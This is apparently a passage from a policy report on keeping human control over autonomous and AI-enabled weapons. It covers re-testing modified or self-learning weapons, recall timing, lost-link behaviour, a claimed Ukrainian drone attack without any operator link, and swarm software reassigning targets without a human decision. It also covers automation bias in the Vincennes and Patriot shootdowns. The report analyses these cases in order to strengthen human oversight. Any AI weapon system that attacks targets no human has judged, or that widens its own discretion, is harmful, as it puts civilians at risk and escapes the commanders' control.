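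The directive calls for testing against adaptive opponents who use realistic countermeasures. This is worthwhile, but a test team can try only the countermeasures it thinks of, and it has usually stopped working on the weapon by the time the enemy captures one. Testing is more reliable for finding the conditions in which a weapon fails than for predicting how often it will fail in war. If a weapon performs badly in smoke, its approval should forbid use in smoke, whatever its average result.

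### When a changed weapon needs a new review

Test results apply to the version of a weapon that was tested, and software can change every week. The directive requires a new senior review, again in two stages, if a modified weapon "substantially" differs from the approved one in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. Smaller changes still need testing to show they haven't weakened critical safety features. The directive doesn't define "substantially". Its working group advises on whether a weapon needs review when a military service asks, so the people who want to make the change are the first to judge whether it might need one.

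The ICRC's 2006 guidance extends Article 36 reviews to weapons that a state modifies after approving them. The Pentagon's memorandum on counter-drone weapons is looser about safety reviews. The services won't repeat a review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". That rule avoids needless reviews of identical systems, but someone may have to test a change to find out whether it creates a new risk.

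Three changes to the radar-hunting weapon show how the rules would apply.

| Change | What happens to the old test results | What the American rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the software to ignore harvesters | The new version may make mistakes that the old one didn't | New tests and a legal review; senior review if the algorithm differs substantially |
| Engineers add a target profile for missile launchers | They contain nothing about objects that resemble launchers | New tests and a legal review; probably a senior review |
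| The weapon updates its own software after every mission | They describe a version that no longer exists | The rules for modified weapons, with none written for constant change |

After retraining, a strict tester would restart the count of error-free trials from zero. Nobody can run 30,000 live trials a month, but engineers can quickly replay 30,000 recorded scenes through the new version and compare its mistakes with the old version's. This should catch a version that has become worse at familiar scenes. Engineers can then use a smaller number of new flights to test whatever the retraining was meant to change.

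Reviewers also need to know what changed. Since 8 September 2026, Pentagon rules have required human approval of AI-generated changes to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rules also require a record of the AI models and significant datasets used to generate or test software. This record would help a reviewer decide whether a change is substantial.

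Weapons that keep learning after fielding are the hardest to test and review. Most AI systems learn from a fixed set of data and then stay the same until engineers retrain them, but a continual learning system keeps updating itself with new data. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* argues that certification loses much of its meaning for such a system, because it establishes only that the system met certain requirements at one point in time. The enemy can also use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort what the weapon learns. The article proposes clear limits on where such weapons operate, continuous monitoring, and reliable ways to switch them off or reassess them.

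A simpler rule would let the weapon record data but not change itself. Engineers would retrain a copy, test it and load the new version only after approval. Updates would take longer, so a new decoy might keep working for days. But the enemy couldn't teach the weapon anything without giving its engineers a chance to notice, and the version in use would have been tested. Changes that a weapon makes during a mission raise the same problem and leave even less time to check them.

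### Who does the testing

Congress created an independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, partly because a programme office usually wants its own weapon to pass. The test office approves the operational test plans of major programmes and others on its oversight list.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He called some of its work redundant and argued that this redundancy affected how quickly the Pentagon could deploy weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025).

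The size of the staff cut depends on the starting point. The office had 94 people just before the order and was due to lose about half of them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, started from 126 authorised civilian posts, which the order reduced to 30. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). A later Military Times article, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), put the budget cut at nearly 80 percent. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) gives a cut of two-thirds in the Pentagon's latest budget request.

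The oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a single year. In February 2026, it included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a fast-track route for new weapons. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. The auditors warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but they didn't identify a case of this happening. Directive 3000.09 still requires testing for weapons that aren't on the list, but the service buying the weapon does most of the checking.

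The public can also check less. By August 2026 the office had put its annual reports, including ones that had been public for years, behind a login that requires a Pentagon identity card. An official said adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a profile of American weaknesses. The concern is reasonable, since a list of conditions that confuse a drone would help an enemy create them. The Pentagon could address this concern by publishing the number of trials and mistakes while withholding the conditions. Congress would still have the figures it needs to ask whether 300 trials were enough.

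Project Agincourt, which Hegseth started on 30 September 2026 to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command, will try out a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a single joint task force as the one to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. The people who will send a weapon into combat have good reason to want its faults found, but they are also the most likely to be in a hurry for it.

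### Certification before the contract

In 2026 ARI urged Congress to require AI systems to meet standards for robustness, verification, human oversight, explainability and privacy before the Pentagon awards a contract for them. Each system would come with a model card, a standard document describing its training data, the gaps in that data, the conditions in which testers have validated it, its known ways of failing and the uses for which it isn't certified. For the radar weapon, those uses might include operating on farmland at harvest time.

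Others would make human control part of procurement. The 2020 study from SIPRI and the ICRC recommended that states consider criteria for human control when they research, develop and acquire weapons. A buyer could turn these criteria into contract terms, such as adjustable limits or access to the training data for the buyer's own legal review. Requiring such features in a contract is much cheaper than adding them to ten thousand finished drones.

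The main objection is that certification delays getting weapons to troops. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said in November 2025, as Military Times reported. He argues that troops can also die because a weapon arrives late. Certification might also favour large firms that can afford the paperwork. There may also be no finished weapon to test before the contract.

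ARI replies that certification is meant to give programme managers, operators and Congress the same account of what a system can and can't do, not to constrain operational flexibility. It also argues that the choice of training data and the range of tested conditions largely determine how well people can oversee a weapon, and that these are hard to change once troops depend on it. The reply is good on documentation, because a competent manufacturer should already know most of what goes on the card. It is weaker on testing, because testing does take time and a certificate issued before the contract is little evidence about a version released a year later.

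Approving weapons in stages would answer much of the objection. The memorandum on weapons against drones already allows interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable. After 300 trials without a failure, a commander might get permission to use the radar weapon for three months, only over unpopulated ground and for at most eight attacks per mission. Wider use would require more trials and a review of the first missions.

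Congress may also put the directive's review process into law, which would prevent a defence secretary from abolishing it by rewriting the directive. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would do this, add criteria for testing and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. A repository of near misses would be particularly useful to testers, because it would record failures in conditions a test range can't reproduce.

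## Changing a system's task during combat

A weapon that has passed its tests and reviews leaves with a task assignment, which specifies what to look for or attack, where, for how long and how many times. Circumstances can change after it leaves. For example, a bus may turn onto the road, the target may drive away or a more important target may appear. Retasking changes the assignment after the weapon has left, while a recall stops an attack or mission already under way.

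The US Navy has been able to redirect some missiles in flight for about two decades. The version of the Tomahawk cruise missile it introduced in 2004 has a satellite link, which operators can use to switch the missile to one of several alternative targets stored in its memory or to send it the coordinates of a new one. In a 2015 test off California, a Tomahawk changed course to hit a moving ship, using information from an aircraft that was watching the ship. Either kind of change takes only a short message, but planners have had time to study the stored targets, while they may have had only a few minutes to examine new coordinates.

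### Who may order which change

The table starts with the change that needs the least new judgement and ends with the one that needs the most.

| Change | Who should be able to order it | What they must reassess |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Anyone in the chain of command who can reach the weapon | Where the weapon will come down |
| Delay | The operator, up to the approved end time; after that, the commander | Whether civilians have arrived and whether the fuel will last |
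| New target of the same type | The mission commander, or an officer with delegated authority | What the new target is, what surrounds it and whether the expected harm is proportionate |
| New area | The commander who set the old area, or a superior | All of that, plus protected sites, friendly troops and whether the tests covered such surroundings |
| New type of target | A senior commander with a legal adviser, and only for a target profile that reviewers have approved | All of that, plus how often the weapon mistakes other objects for this type |
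| Looser rules of engagement | The authority that issued the rules | The whole mission |

The authority to recall a weapon should be broad because attackers must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. An operator who sees children beside a radar shouldn't need a senior officer's approval to recall the weapon. A mistaken recall usually means losing one weapon and missing one target. The harm can be greater when soldiers under fire are waiting for the strike, so the operator should tell the commander immediately, but recall the weapon without waiting for an answer.

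A delay can be harmful because information about civilians gets older. For the radar-hunting weapons in the valley, an extra hour would cut the estimated chance that the road by the ridge is still empty from 85 to 69 percent.

American doctrine calls attacks on targets that appear too late for normal planning "dynamic targeting". Staff still estimate civilian casualties, based on the weapon's blast and the target's surroundings, and a higher estimate generally requires a more senior officer's approval. Switching from one radar to an identical one requires a new estimate, because the second may stand beside a clinic. The ICRC holds that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon. If so, giving a weapon in flight a new target seems to begin a new attack, and whoever sends the order has to judge whether that attack is lawful.

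Nobody in the field should be able to add a type of target that the weapon has never been tested against. If the radar-hunting weapon already has an approved profile for missile launchers, a senior commander could unlock that profile. Otherwise the request should go back to the reviewers, even if the launchers are tempting targets.

Rules of engagement are orders about when a military may use force. Changing "attack only radars that are transmitting" to "attack any radar" would loosen them, as would letting a weapon strike closer to houses. There is little reason to send such a change to a weapon in flight. A commander who needs looser rules can recall the weapon, request the change and issue a new assignment, although this will sometimes mean losing the target.

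Small changes also add up. An operator who may move a search area 2 km at a time could move it five times, leaving it 10 km away over a village that nobody has assessed. The software should therefore measure every change from the assignment the commander approved, not from the latest version.

When several crews can command the same weapon, they need to know which of them has authority over it. In an Australian test in December 2025, an uncrewed MQ-28 aircraft flew with a crewed fighter and fired a missile at a target drone. An operator aboard a third aircraft, an E-7A radar plane, held the authority to fire, rather than the fighter crew. This arrangement needs a rule for what happens if the E-7A leaves or loses contact. The rule might let the fighter crew recall the MQ-28 but not authorize it to fire.

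### One retasking from start to finish

In the valley mission, eight loitering weapons are flying towards a ridge to search for two models of radar. They fly at 50 metres per second, so their 20-minute flight covers 60 km. Suppose that operators can reach them until about 10 km before the ridge, where enemy jamming begins to block their links. The commander has left out two other radars at the edge of a village in the south.

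Seven minutes after launch, the crew of a surveillance drone sees one of those two radars drive away and stop in a disused quarry 3 km from the village. The crew reports the time, the position and how sure it is. The staff check that the crew never lost sight of the vehicle, because if it passed behind trees, the crew could have mistaken another lorry for it.

The commander has to decide, because the quarry is outside the approved search area. A legal adviser and the staff find one farmhouse, 700 metres from the quarry and well outside the blast radius. Destroying this radar would help aircraft cross the south of the valley. The commander diverts one weapon and allows it to search within 500 metres of the quarry for ten minutes and to attack once. The weapons fly another 12 km in the four minutes this takes.

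The operator then sends an authenticated order that specifies the weapon, the assignment being replaced, the new limits and when the order expires. The weapon's software checks that the order came from an authorised sender and that the new limits are within the approved maximum. If any check fails, the weapon keeps its old assignment and reports the rejection.

The weapon's acknowledgement should contain the whole assignment as the software has stored it, much as a pilot reads an instruction back to an air traffic controller. A reply of "received" wouldn't reveal a mistyped coordinate. The operator compares the stored assignment with the one sent and watches the weapon turn south, preferably on a separate radar, because an error in the weapon's own position estimate would also appear in the position it reports. Once the operator has confirmed the change, the staff record it and tell the crews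 of nearby aircraft. Seven weapons continue to the ridge, and the mission is still limited to eight attacks.

If the acknowledgement never arrives, the operator can't tell whether the weapon missed the order or accepted it but its reply was lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem. Over a link that can lose messages, no finite number of confirmations makes both ends certain that they agree. Until the operator knows which assignment the weapon is carrying out, strikes at both the quarry and the ridge have to remain acceptable, and friendly troops should keep away from both.

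### How late a recall can be

A recall arrives in time only if somebody starts it far enough from the target:

minimum distance = speed × (time to notice + time to decide + time to send)

Suppose an operator needs 15 seconds to notice a civilian lorry beside the radar, 15 to decide to recall the weapon and 10 to get the order through. A weapon flying at 50 metres per second covers 2,000 metres in those 40 seconds, so it must be at least 2 km from the target when the lorry appears. If it is only 1.5 km away, it will hit ten seconds before the recall order could arrive.

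| Speed | 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s (loitering weapon) | 0.5 km | 2 km | 6 km |
| 240 m/s (typical cruise missile) | 2.4 km | 9.6 km | 29 km |
| 1,000 m/s (fast missile) | 10 km | 40 km | 120 km |

The 2 km is a minimum, because the weapon also needs time to turn away. If recalls take 40 seconds on average and their times follow a bell curve, half of those that start at 2 km will come too late. With a standard deviation of 10 seconds, a commander who wants 95 percent of recalls to arrive in time should allow about 56 seconds, or 2.8 km.

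Jamming can move the limit much further out. In the valley mission, the link fails 10 km from the ridge. A recall has to reach the weapons before then, so the operator must start it at 12 km, four minutes before the weapons arrive. The staff can usefully start a recall only in the first 16 of the 50 minutes between launch and the end of the search.

Another problem is that a drone's own camera may show that something is wrong too late for the operator to recall the drone. The American-designed Hornet, now in use in Ukraine, can hit a target at 200 km/h, or about 56 metres per second, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* says that its cameras can acquire a target from 300 to 500 metres away on average, which leaves between five and nine seconds before impact. An operator who needs 40 seconds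 would have to start the recall when the drone was 2.2 km from the target, before its camera could show what was wrong. The warning would have to come from something closer to the target, such as a second drone.

People can steer a weapon all the way to its target and still be unable to prevent unintended harm. On 12 April 1999, an American crew used a video link to guide a bomb towards a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia. A passenger train came onto the bridge just before impact, and at least ten people died. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said the crew had less than a second to react. NATO later admitted showing reporters the video at about three times its real speed, but even the actual time would have been far too short for a 40-second recall. The crew then launched a second bomb, which also hit the train. Experts advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former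 Yugoslavia disagreed about whether the second attack was reckless.

A commander can avoid having to recall a weapon in time by having it attack only if a go-ahead arrives before it reaches a set point. American nuclear bombers flew under such a system during the Cold War and would have turned back unless they received a further order. If the valley's weapons followed it, the staff would check the road again and send the go-ahead before the weapons reached the 10 km line. The weapons would turn away if no message came. But an enemy who extended the jamming beyond that line could block the go-ahead and stop the whole attack.

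### What a weapon does when the link fails

A weapon can lose contact with its operator even without jamming. According to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a Ukrainian report based on one by Business Insider, steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes break the Hornet drone's connection to the Starlink satellites. The operator may therefore lose contact during the final dive, just when they might want to call off the attack, so someone has to decide in advance what the weapon will do if that happens.

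| Behaviour | Case for it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Ends the attack and saves the weapon | The weapon may get lost or lead the enemy to its base |
| Wait | Gives the link time to recover | It uses fuel and becomes easier to shoot down |
| End the mission | Rules out any attack without contact | The enemy can stop every attack by jamming |
| Continue within the old limits | Allows an approved attack to survive jamming | Nobody can recall it |
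| Continue with wider discretion | May exploit chances the commander didn't foresee | It may make attacks that nobody has judged |

Expensive reusable aircraft are usually programmed to return if they lose their control link, but the software and navigation this depends on can also fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link. Its software should have made it turn back, but it flew into restricted airspace near Washington. A year earlier, the US Air Force shot down one of its own Reaper drones over Afghanistan after the crew lost control and the drone headed for the border.

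A weapon waiting for a failed link to return needs a deadline, because it must do something else before its fuel runs out. Ending the mission is the safest choice for civilians, provided the weapon comes down somewhere empty. The Storm Shadow, an Anglo-French cruise missile, can fly to a chosen crash point if it can't identify its target and the risk of other damage is high. Designers could use the same response for a failed link.

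The objection to ending the mission when the link drops is that it lets the enemy protect targets by jamming. Many Ukrainian crews get around this with a function called target lock. A person finds the target and marks it for the drone's camera, and the guidance software keeps tracking it if the link is lost. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, called this "very useful", according to UNIAN.

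The case for continuing within the old limits is strongest here, because a person has chosen the individual target and the attack will be over in seconds. The attack still depends on the software following the right object along a clear path. Militarnyi mentions reports of misses in which the Hornet's automatic lock failed to account for small obstacles.

The case for letting a weapon continue after it loses contact is weaker if it is still searching for a target. It may have half an hour of flight left, no person has chosen the object it will hit, and nobody can call off its attack if a family arrives. The commander in the valley accepted this because the target types, area, time and number of attacks were all tightly limited. With looser limits, the weapons should turn back when they lose contact.

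Supporters of wider discretion for machines can point to the discretion armies give people. Under mission command, which NATO has adopted as its overall command philosophy, a commander explains the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. A lieutenant who loses radio contact is supposed to adapt the plan instead of waiting for orders. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) share Devitt's preference for "command" over "control", which they think implies machines with little autonomy and commanders who micromanage them. But they assess several principles of mission command as both applicable and inapplicable to machines, depending on the context.

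The comparison with a lieutenant fails mainly because a lieutenant adapts after noticing that the situation has changed, while a weapon programmed to widen its own discretion would do so because a signal had stopped. The loss of a signal has no bearing on whether a wider attack is lawful. A lieutenant can also be punished for a criminal decision. The enemy could trigger the weapon's change by switching on a jammer, perhaps when the weapon was near a town. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles be unable, after losing communications, to attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

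The best choice for the valley depends on where the link fails. If it fails five minutes after launch, the staff haven't yet checked the road a second time, so the weapons should wait a few minutes and then end the mission. If it fails at the expected line and the staff have sent the go-ahead, the weapons can continue within the old limits. When contact returns, each weapon should report what it has done before accepting new orders, and discard any that have lapsed.

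Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that the American directive leaves some doubt about what counts as "appropriate" judgment where radio links are contested, and recommends a doctrinal memorandum on when commanders may take humans out of the loop. A list of permitted responses to a lost link would be useful in that memorandum.

### The Ukrainian claim of June 2026

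On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported a claim that drones had killed people without any link to an operator, according to Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, made the claim to the magazine at a press event held by the Ukrainian embassy. He said that about two years earlier, ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a "Terminator" mode and attacked targets they had found themselves. Crews later inspected the area with piloted drones and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

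"There is no connection to the drone at all," Kokhanovskyy said, adding that everything it saw would be killed. By his account, the crew never intended to have a link, and the drones carried out the assignment they had left with. Some retellings suggest instead that the drones attacked on their own because they had lost contact. Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, writes that they lost touch with the operator after entering the area. The main problem was the assignment, because an order to destroy everything in an area doesn't limit the type of target or make an exception for a soldier who surrenders.

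Very little of this is confirmed. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes the account as confirmation by a drone manufacturer, but the manufacturer is also the source of the claim. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. The account would be hard to check independently. Kokhanovskyy said nobody could see video from the drones, and Small Wars Journal notes that weapons without a data link may leave few other records.

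Small Wars Journal reports that Kokhanovskyy wants those rules changed and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step. That might tempt him to exaggerate, though admitting to a test that seems to conflict with his country's rules also carries some risk. A one-off test in 2024 is plausible and would be consistent with Zhluktenko's statement that all the systems now on the battlefield have a human in the loop to a considerable extent.

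It is also uncertain whether this would have been the first case. In 2021, a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data connection. The panel didn't establish whether any drone had attacked a person that way.

### Protecting the channel for orders

A link that lets a commander change a weapon's task would also be useful to an enemy. An enemy who could forge orders might recall every weapon, or send one towards a hospital so that its owner would be blamed. Even an enemy who could only listen to the link might learn where the weapons were going and move the target.

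Authentication should establish that an authorised person sent the order and that nobody has altered it. The weapon must also check that the order is new, since an enemy might record a genuine recall and transmit it again the next night. Encryption keeps the contents secret. Security is easy to neglect on links that seem less important. In 2009, US officials acknowledged that insurgents in Iraq had intercepted unencrypted video from American drones, although there was no sign that they had taken control of any of the aircraft.

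Stronger protection can also block a genuine order, as with the locks on nuclear weapons. An operator who has seconds to stop a strike can't wait for a colleague to find a code. One answer is to require stricter checks for orders that loosen limits than for orders that tighten them. A single operator could send a recall, while a new area or type of target would need two people's approval. Even recalls need authentication, because a forged one could ruin a mission, but a forged order to attack a new target could kill people no commander meant to attack.

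Authentication can't show whether a genuine order is a good one, or whether software between the commander and the weapon has changed the order's meaning. The second problem is becoming more important as the Pentagon tries to let troops direct groups of machines by speaking to them.

### Groups of machines that divide their own tasks

In January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and its partners offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that would turn a person's speech, text or touch into detailed instructions for a group of uncrewed vehicles. One partner is the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which continues the Replicator drone programme (Defense One, 2026). Its director, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, wants people to state the effects, constraints, timing and priorities they have in mind instead of clicking through menus. He also said that the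 human must always clearly understand "what the system is doing and why" (DIU, 2026).

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes a sample order that shows how hard that is. The order has vehicles hold position and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A sergeant would probably know what the commander meant by a threat and what to do if one crossed the line. Software would need both in writing. Otherwise, it might treat the end of the waiting period as permission to attack, adding a new type of target or loosening a rule of engagement when the order was only to hold.

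Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites unnamed people who said OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions for two of the competing companies and would have no role in targeting authority. But a translation that drops the word "not" can still change a target. The orchestrator should show the commander the exact assignment before sending it and prompt the commander for any missing limits. AI Spectrum India describes the intended commands as logged and auditable, which would help investigators but would not stop a misheard order from being carried out.

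According to Breaking Defense, getting the software to adapt its plan to new information without stopping to ask the human will probably be one of the harder technical problems. Under the guidance, the software has to work when contact is intermittent, and its displays must prevent "false assumptions of control". If a drone last reported four minutes ago, the screen should show that instead of moving its icon smoothly along the planned route. Otherwise, one person watching many machines could believe an order had reached all of them.

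Software that divides tasks among a group of machines typically scores each pairing of a machine and a task, for example by flying time and remaining fuel, and chooses the set of pairings with the best total score. When the enemy shoots down a machine or a new task appears, the software calculates again. This lets the group recover from losses faster than any staff could replan, but it can also change which machine attacks which target without a human decision.

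Suppose a commander has approved attacks on an army lorry 15 metres from an occupied house and on a tank in an open field. The drone meant for the lorry has a small charge that endangers people within 10 metres. The drone meant for the tank carries eight times as much explosive and endangers people within about 20 metres. The enemy shoots down the smaller drone, and the software sends the larger one to the lorry because the lorry has a higher score than the tank. The commander approved both targets, but the family in the house is now inside the danger area, and nobody has judged whether destroying the lorry justifies the risk to them.

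The smaller drone may also have lost only its link. If the software counts it as destroyed but it still hits the lorry, the larger drone will arrive minutes later, when people may have gathered to help the wounded. When a group of drones shares a limit on attacks, a drone that goes silent may or may not have used one, so the cautious rule is to count it as having attacked.

A bigger change comes when the software can add targets it has found to the list of tasks. The software would then be selecting targets, which would make the group an autonomous weapon even if each drone worked as before. In a Pentagon experiment called Swarm Forge in January 2026, one drone led three others in striking three simulated tanks. The official video's narrator said the lead drone would "identify what needs to be hit", but the contractor, Auterion, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the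 targets. By the Pentagon's definitions, the first description sounds like an autonomous weapon and the second like a semi-autonomous one.

Exercises have moved in this direction for some time. The journalists Harter and Whittell describe one at Fort Benning, Georgia, in which a person with a laptop assigned objectives to a swarm that then manoeuvred and attacked without further instructions. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* describes true military swarming as largely unproven in combat, so there is little public evidence of how often reallocation goes wrong.

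Commanders could limit the risk by approving pairings of weapons with targets instead of only a list of targets. Eight weapons and eight targets make 64 possible pairings, which a staff could review, and far fewer if many of the weapons are identical. No staff could review all 40,320 ways to send one weapon to each target. In the earlier example, commanders would allow the larger drone to attack the tank but not the lorry. The software could then reallocate tasks among the permitted pairings until the information used to approve them became too old. If no permitted pairing remained for a target, the software would refer the decision to a person, and if it couldn't reach one, it would not attack that target.

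This method would miss harm that depends on the combination of attacks. For example, a village may have two bridges that are both lawful targets. Either is safe to destroy while the other stands, but destroying both would trap the villagers. The commander has to write a separate rule against attacking one bridge once a drone has been sent to the other.

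## Keeping operators' judgement real under pressure

Software that refers a doubtful target to a person prevents a mistake only if that person can recognise the mistake and stop the attack. Approval may take one click, and the log entry is the same whether the operator studied the evidence or trusted the machine. To judge a target, an operator needs time to examine it, information from outside the system that proposed it, knowledge of when that system tends to be wrong, and real freedom to refuse.

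Time is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in a day, about as many as US forces claimed to have struck on the first day of the war with Iran. One person spending 20 seconds on each could review them all in under six hours. At ten minutes each, the review would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. That is a small staff for a campaign of that size, although finding enough qualified people may be harder than paying them.

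Extra time helps operators only if they have something new to look at. Someone who checks a target against the same record the software used, such as the outdated one in Minab, learns only whether the software read it correctly. Operators also need to know the system's weaknesses. If they know it mistakes harvesters for radars, they can check a target in a wheat field more carefully.

An operator's freedom to refuse depends partly on paperwork. If a refusal requires a written explanation and an approval doesn't, a tired operator will tend to approve. Operators should also be able to refuse without proving the machine wrong, because often they won't be able to tell whether it is right.

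Without these things, people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias. They may act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Warnings about AI in targeting usually concern automation bias, but one of the worst failures of a highly computerised weapon happened when its data were correct.

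### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield, and flew towards the ship. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the ship first detected the aircraft about seven minutes before the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds.

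The crew's first error was misidentifying the airliner. Aircraft answer an electronic query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), with a code. The airliner sent a civilian code throughout its flight, but the sailor in charge of identification also received a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. He had selected the airliner on his screen, but his equipment kept querying the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had left it, so the military code could have come from an aircraft on the ground there.

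One officer suggested the aircraft might be a commercial flight. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the published timetable but didn't find the flight, partly because the control room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. Then one of the ship's guns jammed, and when the ship turned hard to bring another to bear, loose objects flew around the room.

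The second error was about altitude. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The ship's recordings show that it was climbing throughout and had reached almost 13,000 feet when the ship fired its missiles. Medical specialists brought in by the investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew member was so sure of an attack that he unconsciously made the evidence fit it. Rogers's adviser on air threats passed the report on as fact. A display in front of the adviser gave the correct altitude, but he didn't look at it, and he later testified that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable. The large screens that Rogers used could not show altitude in real time.

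General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought this report might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. The American military was investigating itself, and it put much of the blame on Iran. But the investigation's timeline is fairly convincing because it comes from data tapes that contradict the crew's account.

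The ship's Aegis system worked as designed. The investigating officer thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had used its data alone. In the official record, Crowe points out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, which contradicts the claim in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) that it correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. The crew had correct readings that could have shown them the aircraft wasn't attacking, but they misread or ignored them.

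The investigating officer recommended no disciplinary action. He proposed an option to show altitude on the large screens, a way to make the IFF query follow a selected aircraft, and training that included simulated airliners. According to McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, this incident and the 1987 attack on the USS Stark also led the Navy to begin TADMUS, a research programme on tactical decision making under stress. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype aid from that programme for officers in a ship's control room. The team's early tests indicated that existing systems did not serve even experienced decision makers well.

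### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew fired in self-defence and killed both men on board.

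The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises Britain's inquiry, which found a long chain of causes. The Patriot software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. Patriot could also have checked for a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

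The crew therefore had almost nothing to check the software against. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The crew had followed their rules of engagement, but the board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

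On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the software had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, according to Hawley's study for the Army Research Laboratory, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in that war, two of them friendly aircraft.

Even fairly accurate software could cause this. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have added about four false missiles to the nine real ones. The operating procedure was largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

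Hawley found that earlier tests had shown Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but that this information never reached the operators' training. In a briefing reported by Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let some of the officers' other skills atrophy. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

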